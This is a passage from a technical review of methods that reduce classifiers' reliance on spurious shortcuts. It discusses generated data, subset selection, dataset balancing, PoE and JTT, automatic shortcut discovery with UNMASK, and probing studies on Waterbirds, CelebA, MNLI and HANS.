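For image data, the usual repair is to add pictures of the rare groups. An image generator can produce these easily if the groups are labelled, and *SAGE* describes a way to do it without group labels. Pretrained image encoders tend to place pictures with the same background close together, so SAGE clusters the training images within each class by their features in one such encoder, CLIP. Each cluster gets a new token, and the image generator Stable Diffusion learns to produce the cluster's pictures from the prompt "a photo of" followed by the class name and the token. After merging near-duplicate tokens, the method generates as many images as the training set contains, sampling small clusters more often than large ones. It also generates a small set with equal numbers of images from each merged cluster and refits the classifier's last layer on that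 set, as in DFR.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.5% on Waterbirds and from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA. On MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the shortcut is the furniture or other object beside them, it rose from 64.2% to 79.1%. These are high scores for a method that uses no group labels, but most of the gain on the first two datasets doesn't come from better training data:

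| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Adding generic generated images | 70.5 | 44.1 | 65.6 |
| Adding images of rare clusters | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| Original images, last layer refitted on generated ones | 88.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Both | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

Targeting rare clusters matters, since generic images lowered accuracy on two of the datasets. But standard training on the repaired data gained only 4 to 6 points, while refitting the last layer gained far more on Waterbirds and CelebA. The refitting row reports the best result from three sizes of the generated set. The results support using generated images in place of the labelled validation data that DFR needs, but give little support to the claim that standard training is enough once the data are better.

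The clusters also may not reflect the shortcut. A small cluster may contain images with an unusual pose or lighting instead of an unusual background, and the method generates more of those too. On Waterbirds, it found two clusters of 25 images each with mismatched birds and backgrounds. If the training set had no such images, the method would have no such clusters to enlarge.

### Training on a chosen subset

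Repair by selection keeps only part of the data. Group subsampling uses group labels to choose that part, while Fazla and Hashemi (2026) try to choose it without group labels in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. Existing selection methods score each example by how hard it is for the network, usually from its loss during training, but the shortcut distorts that score. For a simplified network, Fazla and Hashemi prove that if the shortcut is strong and common enough, then early in training every bias-aligned example has an expected loss below log 2, the loss from giving two classes equal probability, and every bias-conflicting example has one above it. How hard the bird itself is to recognise makes no difference at that stage, so a common-looking landbird over water gets a high difficulty score and an odd-looking one over land gets a low one.

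Their remedy is to score the shortcut and the task separately. They first train a network that gives more weight to the examples it already fits best, which exaggerates its reliance on the shortcut. They then freeze this network and use it as the bias model while training a second one with PoE. An example's total loss over training measures how hard its background is in the first network and how hard its bird is in the second. The algorithm uses both scores to choose a subset of the data for training an ordinary network.

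With 10% of Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of standard training by 11.33%. Ten percent is about 480 images, and the training set has 240 birds on the wrong background, so a subset of that size could include all of them, which would make it half bias-conflicting. Larger datasets with rarer exceptions would be a harder test. The final training run is standard, but the selection depends on PoE, so the approach still uses a debiasing method at an earlier stage.

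Selection can also remove too much. Gardner and colleagues found that the SNLI examples on which a network's predictions vary most during training contain far fewer correlations between single words and labels than a random sample of the same size. But they point out that a word such as "nobody", which almost always appears in examples labelled contradiction, could almost disappear from the data.

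### Can balancing ever be enough?

Schwartz and Stanovsky, in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), think that balancing has a logical flaw. They agree with Gardner and colleagues that single words are unreliable because context can reverse their meaning, but point out that context can also reverse the meaning of word pairs. For example, a training set might contain four reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the individual words are balanced. A classifier can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs would leave the same problem with triples, and so on.

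Balancing a dataset completely would leave nothing to learn. If no combination of words up to the length of the longest text predicts the label, then the whole text doesn't predict it either. Schwartz and Stanovsky ask, without answering, whether some intermediate degree of balance removes every shortcut and keeps enough signal to learn from, and whether any algorithm could find it.

They also doubt that anyone should want such a dataset. Writers leave most context unstated, so readers rely on what is usually true, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A model trained on balanced data would learn no link between gifts and happiness. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think a model shouldn't use as defaults. Otherwise, they would add more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, so that models learn when a default fails, and let models abstain when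 there is too little context. In one test, a sentiment classifier labelled a review positive with 99.99% confidence, although the reviewer had written only that the film was surprisingly different from what they expected.

The logical part of the argument is correct, but it rules out only a dataset with no exploitable correlation of any kind, which a debiasing method doesn't need. Their own illustration shows how far a dataset can be balanced before the signal disappears. It starts with the XOR function, where the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and balances every pair of inputs by adding four copies with an extra symbol and the opposite label. If the symbol counts as a third input, the eight examples still follow an exact rule, which is XOR without the symbol and its reverse with it, although they say that nothing can then be learned. Balancing pairs has moved the signal into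 triples, and Gardner and colleagues want a signal that lies only in combinations.

A dataset also doesn't have to be balanced for features that the classifier would never use. *UNMASK* (2026) distinguishes between all the attributes that correlate with a label and the possibly smaller set that a trained model relies on. Networks tend to learn simple cues first, so it may be enough to remove the cues that are easier to learn than the task. Which cues those are depends on the network. Schwartz and Stanovsky expect stronger models to find subtler cues, and describe an arms race in which developers filter a dataset until models fail on it, and larger models then solve it within a year or two. On HellaSWAG, a test of common sense built this way, accuracy rose from 47% to 93%. The larger models may have found subtler cues, as Schwartz and Stanovsky expect, or become better at the task, and the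 scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The disagreement about defaults is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues grant that someone who only wants to classify film reviews accurately should use the word "amazing" as a cue, but their standard is for testing whether a machine understands how sentences express sentiment. According to Schwartz and Stanovsky, Eisenstein (2022) concludes that deciding which correlations are spurious takes domain knowledge, which would mean that statistics alone are not enough. Wu and colleagues' procedure already depends on such a decision, because a person chose which features to balance.

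Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalisation. Results from the z-filtered datasets support this, since training on them improved BERT's performance on HANS and SNLI-hard even though many correlations remained.

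## Does the shortcut have to be known in advance?

Wu and colleagues chose by hand which features to balance, and Group DRO needs a label for the background of every training photograph. Both methods require someone to have already noticed the shortcut. MNLI's shortcuts are well known after years of research, but few datasets are studied that closely. Several methods therefore rely on an assumption about how shortcuts behave during training instead of knowledge of the specific shortcut.

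Methods for unknown shortcuts still need some assumptions. If every 3 in a set of coloured digits were red and every 7 green, the data wouldn't show whether the labels referred to shape or colour. A few green 3s labelled "3" would show that the labels referred to shape, provided they weren't labelling errors. The methods have to find such exceptions, and they differ in how they recognise them.

### A small network as the bias model

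Sanh and colleagues assume that a low-capacity network learns mainly shortcuts. They train TinyBERT on the full training set in the standard way, freeze it, and use it as the bias model in a product of experts (PoE), so that the main model learns mostly from examples that TinyBERT gets wrong. They also tried adding ordinary cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.3, to the PoE loss to recover some in-distribution accuracy.

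TinyBERT labelled almost every HANS pair as entailment, so it had learned the overlap shortcut. The table gives the main model's accuracy on HANS, with standard deviations over six runs. The value marked ≈ is inferred from the average over the three heuristics.

| HANS pairs | Standard BERT | PoE | PoE plus cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, entailed | 99.5 ± 0.8 | 71.9 ± 11.4 | 90.2 ± 1.9 |
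| Subsequence, entailed | 99.2 ± 1.2 | 85.9 ± 9.4 | 97.0 ± 1.4 |
| Constituent, entailed | 99.4 ± 0.3 | 85.6 ± 4.4 | 96.3 ± 0.6 |
| Lexical overlap, non-entailed | ≈52 | 74.6 ± 10.5 | 66.0 ± 20.2 |
| Subsequence, non-entailed | 10.0 ± 4.0 | 35.7 ± 8.4 | 18.0 ± 5.5 |
| Constituent, non-entailed | 17.8 ± 1.7 | 53.5 ± 5.6 | 40.1 ± 4.5 |

Averaging accuracy on the entailed and non-entailed pairs for each heuristic distinguishes better judgement from a general shift towards predicting "non-entailment". With PoE, this average rose from about 55% to 61% on subsequence pairs and from 59% to 70% on constituent pairs. On lexical overlap it fell slightly, from about 76% to 73%, because PoE lost more accuracy on entailed pairs than it gained on non-entailed ones. Results also varied widely between runs. With the combined loss, accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs had a standard deviation of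 20 points, so a single run is weak evidence about the method.

TinyBERT had also learned shortcuts within the hypothesis, and it scored 66.9% on MNLI but 46.7% on MNLI-hard. Yet the main model trained with PoE scored 76.5% on MNLI-hard, compared with 77.0% for standard training, and PoE lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 81.4%. Training with the combined loss raised MNLI-hard accuracy to only 77.6%. The main model may therefore keep using a shortcut even when the bias model has learned it.

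The assumption fails if the small network also learns part of the task. Sanh and colleagues suspect that this happened in question answering, where the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. PoE lowered the F1 score on ordinary data from 88.7 to 83.1 and hardly changed the scores on two challenge sets that add a misleading sentence to each passage. A more capable bias model causes the same problem in NLI. When the bias model had 41 million parameters, the main model recognised only 3% of the entailed pairs in HANS.

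Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, object to treating simple features as shortcuts. Colour is a shortcut for reading a coloured digit, but it is the right feature for naming the digit's colour. A small network would solve the colour task almost perfectly, so PoE would give the main model almost nothing to learn from. Anyone who chooses a small bias model must therefore judge that the task is harder than the shortcut, which is a reasonable judgement for entailment.

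### Shortcuts learned first

Utama and colleagues rely on timing instead of network size. In their experiment with a number attached to the hypothesis, BERT's accuracy on examples with a wrong number fell to almost zero early in training. By the end of standard training it had recovered much of the way:

| Share of numbers that were right in training | Test accuracy, all numbers right | Test accuracy, all numbers wrong | Ordinary MNLI |
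|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90.9 | 78.5 | 84.1 |
| 70% | 92.8 | 75.5 | 83.9 |
| 80% | 95.3 | 70.4 | 83.7 |
| 90% | 97.1 | 61.7 | 83.6 |

As the number became more reliable, accuracy on bias-conflicting examples fell by almost 17 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by half a point. Someone who looked only at ordinary test data would not notice the shortcut. Because of the recovery, an early version of the network also shows the shortcut more clearly than the finished one, so the early version is useful as a bias model.

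Predictions from a checkpoint early in normal training were too uncertain, most with a probability of about 0.4. A PoE or reweighting loss would treat such predictions almost like guesses. Utama and colleagues got more confident predictions by training a separate copy of BERT for several epochs on a small random sample, 2,000 examples for MNLI and 500 each for FEVER and QQP. They call this copy a shallow model, although it has the same architecture as the main model. They then use it to label the training examples it was not trained on.

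Ten shallow models were trained on different samples of MNLI to see whether such models reliably learn shortcuts. They scored 79% to 85% on validation examples that an overlap-based model gets right, and 56% to 59% on the rest. When the examples were instead split by whether a hypothesis-only model gets them right, the shallow models scored 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. One run learned nothing and guessed at random, which is easy to detect.

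So the shallow models consistently favoured both known shortcuts, but they also learned other things. They correctly classified more than half of the examples that the overlap-based model gets wrong, whereas a classifier that used only overlap would score close to zero on them. Some of that accuracy may come from other shortcuts. If the rest comes from having learned part of the task itself, debiasing against the shallow models discourages the main model from learning that part.

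Utama and colleagues compared this approach with versions of the same methods that target a known shortcut. Standard BERT scored 61.5% accuracy on HANS, 63.1% on FEVER-Symmetric, and 17.6 F1 on the non-duplicates in PAWS.

| Method | HANS, known | HANS, unknown | FEVER-Symmetric, known | FEVER-Symmetric, unknown | PAWS, known | PAWS, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 68.6 | 66.5 | 65.6 | 51.2 | 69.9 |
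| PoE | 67.9 | 68.5 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 61.2 | 69.4 |
| Confidence regularization | 69.1 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 66.1 | 30.9 | 33.1 |

They conclude that the gains are equally large without prior knowledge of the shortcut. This seems right on HANS, where all the scores are within about a point and a half of each other. It's less clear on FEVER-Symmetric, because the scores for known shortcuts come from other papers. The PoE score is from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who used knowledge of the shortcut to gain about ten points over a standard model that scored 56.5%. The version without prior knowledge gained about two points over a higher baseline.

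PoE did better on PAWS without a named shortcut, but worse on ordinary QQP duplicates, where its F1 score was 77.4, compared with 84.3 when it targeted overlap and 87.9 for standard training. A shallow model captures several patterns and gives less weight to more of the training data, which makes the correction stronger but less precise.

### The errors of a first network

Another group of methods looks for examples that a first network misclassifies. In Learning from Failure (LfF; Nam et al., 2020), one network is trained to rely heavily on the shortcut while a second learns the task. An example gets a large weight in the second network's training if the first network has a high loss on it and the second has a lower one.

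*Just Train Twice* (2021) proposes a simpler method, usually called JTT, which has two steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way, with regularization and early stopping so that it doesn't memorise the exceptions. Collect the training examples it misclassifies in an error set $E$.
2. Train a second network from the start on all the data, multiplying the loss on the error set by a factor λ:

$$L_{\text{JTT}} = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

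JTT doesn't exaggerate the first network's bias or alternate between updates to two networks. *Just Train Twice* describes these alternating updates as a common cause of unstable training. Bias-conflicting examples must make up a much larger share of the first network's errors than of the training set, or the second step will emphasise the wrong examples.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* derives when they will. Suppose the shortcut is right on a share ρ of the examples in each of two classes, and the first network follows the shortcut except on a share ε of examples. It then misclassifies a share ε of the bias-aligned examples and 1 − ε of the bias-conflicting ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of bias-conflicting examples among its errors is

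$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, bias-conflicting examples make up 72% of the error set, compared with 5% of the training set. On data the size of Waterbirds, the error set would contain about 235 of the 240 birds on the wrong background and 91 others. If λ were 20, the bias-conflicting birds would have 43% of the total weight.

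The result is sensitive to both numbers. If the first network departs from the shortcut on 20% of examples, only 17% of its errors are bias-conflicting. The method also becomes less precise as exceptions become rarer. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time instead of 95%, the share falls from 72% to 33%, because even a low error rate on the much larger aligned groups produces more errors than there are exceptions.

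Labelling errors cause a similar problem. Sanh and colleagues found that the MNLI examples TinyBERT gets confidently wrong tend to lie in a region where earlier work had found many mislabelled examples. Giving those examples more weight teaches the second network the wrong labels. The first network can also be too accurate to provide enough errors. *UNMASK* leaves JTT out of its CivilComments tests because standard BERT misclassified only about 3% of the comments, too few for the second step to work.

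### Inferring groups from representations

Some methods infer groups from the first network's internal representations instead of its prediction errors. GEORGE trains a network in the standard way, clusters its representations of the training images within each class, and uses the clusters as groups for Group DRO. ExMap instead clusters heatmaps of the image regions that affected each prediction, since a decision based on the background should produce a different heatmap from one based on the bird.

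A cluster corresponds to a shortcut only if the shortcut is one of the main ways in which images of a class differ. Li and colleagues make this condition precise in a simplified model. The label $y$ and the shortcut value $a$ are each 1 or −1, and they agree with probability ρ. The representation has a coordinate $Ba$ for the shortcut, a coordinate $y$ for the task, and noise that doesn't affect the result below. A larger $B$ means a stronger shortcut. The average representation, or centroid, of class $y$ is then

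$$C_y = \big((2\rho-1)By,\; y\big)$$

The two centroids are mirror images, so an example lies closer to its own class's centroid when its dot product with that centroid is positive. The dot product is

$$(2\rho - 1)B^2\,ay + 1$$

For a bias-aligned example $ay = 1$, so the result is always positive. For a bias-conflicting example $ay = -1$, and the result is negative when $(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$. Every bias-conflicting example then lies closer to the wrong centroid and every bias-aligned example closer to the right one, so distance to the centroids is enough to separate the groups. This condition requires the shortcut coordinate to be at least about 5% larger than the task coordinate when ρ = 0.95, and more than twice as large when ρ = 0.6.

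Their method splits each class by this test and averages the means of the two parts with equal weight to estimate where the class would be centred if the shortcut carried no information. It then fits a scaling and shift for each coordinate to move the training examples towards these centres, and refits the classifier on the adjusted examples. They report an average gain of about 20 points in worst-group accuracy over standard training.

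This assumption is better than treating simple features as shortcuts. In the colour-naming task, colour always agrees with the label, so it doesn't place any correctly labelled example near the wrong centroid. But real images can also lie far from their class's centroid because they are unusual, blurred or mislabelled, and distance doesn't distinguish these images from exceptions to a shortcut.

### Knowledge returns through tuning

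None of these methods needs group labels to train the main model, but most have settings to choose, such as JTT's λ and when to stop training its first network. Researchers usually choose the settings that give the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with known group labels, so somebody must already have identified the shortcut and labelled a sample of images for it.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* sorts methods by the labels they use and reports their worst-group accuracy, with many figures taken from earlier papers. The paper also proposes its own method, neural classification trees (NCT).

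| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 63.3 | 40.3 |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2 | 53.7 |
| ExMap | None | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| NCT | None | 88.0 | 86.1 |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1 | 86.9 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7 | 89.3 |

JTT's 81.1% on CelebA is more than twice the figure for standard training, but average accuracy fell from 95.7% to 88.0%. Setting λ to 1 turns JTT into standard training. Without group labels, someone choosing λ by average validation accuracy would therefore probably pick a value close to 1 and lose most of the gain. Idrissi and colleagues found the same problem with the methods they tested.

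NCT avoids this by estimating the groups in the validation set too. Like JTT, it starts from a network's errors. It splits each class into an "easy" branch for examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" branch for the rest, then trains the network to predict the branch as well as the class. It can repeat the split within each branch. It chooses its settings using the lowest accuracy among the groups of validation images that the network assigns to the first four branches.

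On Waterbirds, the hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the hard branch for blond hair received 73% of blond men, and the easy branch kept 74% of blond women. Blond women outnumber blond men by about 16 to 1 in training, so the hard branch may still contain more women than men. This rough division still produced 86.1% worst-group accuracy.

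These results weaken the claim that methods need group labels for the validation set, but they don't show that the methods would work on a shortcut nobody had studied. Waterbirds' validation set is balanced, so average accuracy on it falls if the classifier relies on the background. Anyone who uses that set benefits from the balance even without seeing the group labels. CelebA's results are better evidence because its validation images keep their natural mix, but researchers have spent years developing and comparing methods on CelebA's shortcut too.

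In text, researchers can tune on HANS, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did with debiased focal loss. HANS has no separate development set, so they choose settings using the same score they report. For methods that don't name a shortcut in advance, tuning on HANS reintroduces knowledge of the shortcut. For example, the confidence threshold that Lyu and colleagues set for TinyBERT strongly affects the HANS score, but MNLI doesn't show which value is best.

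Utama and colleagues avoided this more carefully than most. They chose the sample size and number of epochs using only training data, requiring the shallow model to classify about 60% to 70% of unseen training examples correctly and to give more than 90% of its predictions a probability above 0.9. They took this rule from the experiment with artificial numbers, applied it to three tasks, and kept the challenge sets for the final test. Their results on HANS are therefore some of the best evidence that debiasing can work without a named shortcut.

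### UNMASK: finding the shortcut automatically

The methods above don't identify the shortcut, so nobody can check whether they found a real one. *UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava, instead uses a language model to name candidate shortcuts. Each candidate is a line of code that returns true or false for any example, such as a test for whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never".

The procedure has four stages:

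1. GPT-4o reads small batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples, without their labels, and proposes patterns with code to detect them. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the procedure merges duplicates.
2. A statistical test keeps patterns that are associated with a label. The association must appear in one part of the sample and again in a held-out part, with a correction for the number of tests.
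3. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still holds. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by more than three points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the classifier uses the pattern.
4. The same code divides the training data into groups by pattern and label, which methods such as deep feature reweighting (DFR) can use in place of hand labels.

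The second stage measures association by the odds ratio. Negation in the hypothesis, for example, occurs in 31.6% of contradictions and about 14% of other pairs. The odds of negation are 0.46 in contradictions and 0.16 elsewhere, a ratio of 2.9. *UNMASK* requires a ratio of at least 1.5.

On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns and the first two stages reduced them to ten. Edits confirmed that BERT used nine of these and RoBERTa six:

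| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples | Average change in probability | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words over half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.2 | 38.7% | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 26.2% | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Both |
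| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 6.4% | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 9.1% | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 2.0% | −6.7 | BERT |
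| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0% | −7.4 | Neither |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both networks. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a classifier doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. The principle is sound, but this example is weak evidence for it. The pattern had only 27 usable edits, compared with 421 for ordinary negation, and the average drop was similar for both. With 27 edits, the test would have detected a drop of that size only about a third of the time. Two of the three patterns that RoBERTa appears not to use have similar problems, with 47 and 75 edits.

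The ten patterns also reflect only three shortcuts. Three are versions of word overlap, six involve negation or other absolute words, and one is length. All three shortcuts were already known, and GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of them, since papers on MNLI's shortcuts have been public for years. The prompt even lists word overlap and length ratios as examples of what the code may check. Recovering these shortcuts shows that the procedure works when the answer is familiar, but is weaker evidence of how it would perform on a new dataset.

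The edits seem fairly reliable. A human reviewer found that 94 out of 100 accepted edits preserved the correct label, including 45 of 50 from MNLI. One full run on MNLI cost less than $10. But when an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

### Debiasing with the discovered patterns

*UNMASK* then uses the patterns with several debiasing methods. For PoE, the bias model sees only which patterns each example contains. A weighted version of PoE also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and pattern. CivilComments scores are worst-group accuracy, and all figures are averages of three runs.

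| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| PoE | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Weighted PoE | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| DFR | – | – | 71.8 | 72.1 |

On HANS, weighted PoE raised BERT's score by 12.6 points to 65.0%, but the baseline was unusually low, and 65.0% is within the range that standard BERT reaches in other experiments. Its lead over ordinary PoE was just over a point, which is small given the standard deviation of 4.4 points. DFR didn't help on NLI, and it lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that changing only the last layer can't correct patterns of sentence structure that affect all three labels.

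On CivilComments the order reverses, and DFR does best. Its 71.8% with BERT is slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with hand-labelled groups. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the figures come from separate studies, so the results support saying that automatic groups can match manual ones, but not that they are better. DFR reached 71.8% using only the nine patterns that passed a stricter version of the edit test. With all ten, it scored 70.7%.

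GPT-4o found terms for six of the eight identities without access to the identity labels, missing only "male" and "female". A simpler search for the ten words most associated with a label found only insults. DFR with those words still reached 64.8%, and 68.2% after the statistical filter. With PoE, the simple search beat *UNMASK*, 69.3% to 66.0%. The better way to find shortcuts therefore depends on the debiasing method.

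Deciding whether a pattern should count as a shortcut is harder to automate, because the edit test shows only that a classifier depends on the pattern, not whether it should. Of the patterns in CivilComments, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect on the classifier, at about 67 points. But an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so a good moderator would use it too.

Ravuru and Srivastava think the test helps with this distinction. On two sets of film reviews, the first two stages selected words such as "excellent" and "terrible", but edits showed that BERT didn't depend on any of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test. They explain that these words express the sentiment itself. However, an edit that removes "excellent" must keep the review positive, so it leaves or adds other evidence for the same label. The classifier's prediction should therefore stay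 the same whether or not it used the word. The result for insults on CivilComments shows that the test won't always exclude legitimate evidence.

Code can't express every shortcut either. Tone, topic and writing style are hard to reduce to a line of Python, and this version works only on text. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two stages on human preferences between chatbot answers, they found patterns in length, formatting and apologies in most categories. In one category, none of 95 candidates survived. They acknowledge that they can't tell from this procedure whether that category has no surface shortcuts or only ones that the code can't describe.

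### What could settle the question

The evidence so far suggests that developers can often train a classifier without identifying the shortcut, but usually need to know it to choose settings and judge the result. A more decisive test would hide the shortcut from developers. An organiser could build several datasets with different shortcuts and release only training and validation data from the same source, without group labels or artificial balancing. Developers would have to fix every setting before the organiser tested their classifiers on examples where the shortcut fails.

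One dataset should have a shortcut that is harder to learn than the task, since methods based on small networks or early training rely on it being easier. Another should have no shortcut, to show how much accuracy a method loses when there is nothing to correct. A third should contain many labelling errors, which could mislead JTT and the methods based on distance. The organiser would also need to run the same methods with the shortcut fully specified, from the same baseline and over many seeds, because the existing comparison on FEVER-Symmetric combines figures from different baselines.

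If methods that are not told the shortcut performed nearly as well as methods that are, developers would not need to know it in advance. If they did so only when tuned on balanced validation data, developers would need at least a small sample of bias-conflicting examples, and it would make sense to collect one before trying to label a whole training set.

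## Is the shortcut removed or only hidden?

A higher score on HANS shows that a classifier relies less on word overlap for its predictions, but its representations may still contain that information. Igbaria and Belinkov treat such a hidden shortcut as a risk, while deep feature reweighting (DFR) works even though the shortcut remains in the frozen features.

### Probing and compression

A word-overlap probe takes only a frozen BERT's vector for a sentence pair as input and predicts whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

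The probe's accuracy can mislead because it doesn't reflect how many training examples the probe needed. A probe trained on many examples can learn from faint traces of the shortcut, and two probes can reach the same accuracy when one needed 500 examples and the other 20,000. Accuracy also can't rise much further once it passes 90%.

*Compression* takes this effort into account. Imagine a sender who has to transmit the probe's labels to a receiver who already has the representations. The sender transmits a small first portion at full cost, and both sides train the same probe on it. The probe's predictions then shorten the code for the next portion, because a label with predicted probability $p$ costs only $-\log_2 p$ bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all $n$ labels:

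$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big), \qquad C = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ is the number of portions, and $\theta_i$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ examples. If the probe learns quickly, the total code length is short and the compression $C$ is high.

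### More robust predictions, more extractable shortcuts

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov used linear probes to look for three shortcuts: full word overlap, a hypothesis that is a subsequence of the premise, and any of 27 negative words in the hypothesis or claim. Half the examples in each probing dataset contained the shortcut. They trained BERT with debiased focal loss (DFL), product of experts (PoE) and confidence regularization, with five random seeds per model. As controls, they also probed a BERT with random weights, one that was only pretrained, and one with standard training.

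The table shows their results on MNLI. The bias model was a model using overlap features, a copy of BERT trained on a small sample, or TinyBERT. "Joint" means the bias and main models were trained together. Each HANS column gives accuracy on non-entailed pairs for the heuristic named in its heading.

| Model | Overlap compression | Overlap probe accuracy | HANS, lexical overlap | Subsequence compression | HANS, subsequence |
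|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Standard training | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| DFL, overlap features, joint | 4.0 | 92.6 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| PoE, overlap features, joint | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Confidence regularization, small sample | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| DFL, small sample | 4.1 | 92.2 | 57.1 | 3.9 | 38.4 |
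| DFL, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |
| DFL, TinyBERT, joint | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |
| PoE, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| PoE, TinyBERT, joint | 4.2 | 92.0 | 73.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |

Standard training made both shortcuts easier to extract than pretraining alone did, and all eight debiased models made them easier still. The overlap probe's training set has 18,542 labels, which take 18,542 bits to encode without any representation. Standard BERT's representation reduces this to about 5,800 bits, and the best debiased model's to about 3,800. The probe's accuracy differs by only four points between those two models.

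Two further tests support the link with debiasing. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing by raising DFL's focusing parameter γ from 1 to 4, compression rose for both shortcuts. They also probed for nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, and the results show that debiased models don't simply have richer representations of everything. For eight of the properties, average compression in the debiased models was within about 7% of standard BERT's, while for overlap it was 13% to 53% higher. The baseline for the ninth property, sentence length, was very unstable.

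The broader claim, that more robust models encode more of the shortcut, has weaker support. Six of the seven correlations between compression and challenge-set gains were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. But each covers only six to eight models, and none is significant at the usual 5% level. There are also exceptions on SNLI, where standard BERT had an overlap compression of 4.6. Confidence regularization lowered it to 4.2, and DFL with a separately trained TinyBERT to 4.1, although both did better than standard BERT on HANS.

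The size of the effect also varies. For negative words, compression rose from 3.5 to between 4.4 and 5.2 on SNLI, but only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31 on FEVER. Lyu and colleagues found that their contrastive method made shortcuts harder to extract on SNLI and FEVER as well as MNLI. Debiasing therefore often makes shortcuts easier to extract, but not always.

### Why debiasing can strengthen the trace

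The likely cause is that a network must recognise biased examples to treat them differently. Confidence regularization requires this directly. If the target for an entailed pair is 0.47 when overlap is high and 0.90 when it is low, the network can match those targets only by detecting overlap or something closely related to it.

With debiased focal loss, the weights can turn the shortcut around. Suppose there are two labels and the shortcut is right on a share ρ of examples, with a bias model that gives its prediction exactly that probability. Bias-aligned examples then have a total weight of $\rho(1-\rho)^\gamma$ and bias-conflicting ones $(1-\rho)\rho^\gamma$. The ratio of conflicting to aligned weight is

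$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\rho^\gamma}{\rho\,(1-\rho)^\gamma} = \left(\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)^{\gamma-1}$$

At γ = 1, the aligned and conflicting examples have equal total weight, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label in the weighted data. At γ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the conflicting examples have nine times the total weight of the aligned ones, so high overlap becomes strong evidence against entailment. The network can then lower its loss by encoding overlap and predicting non-entailment when it is high. This would explain why compression rose with γ.

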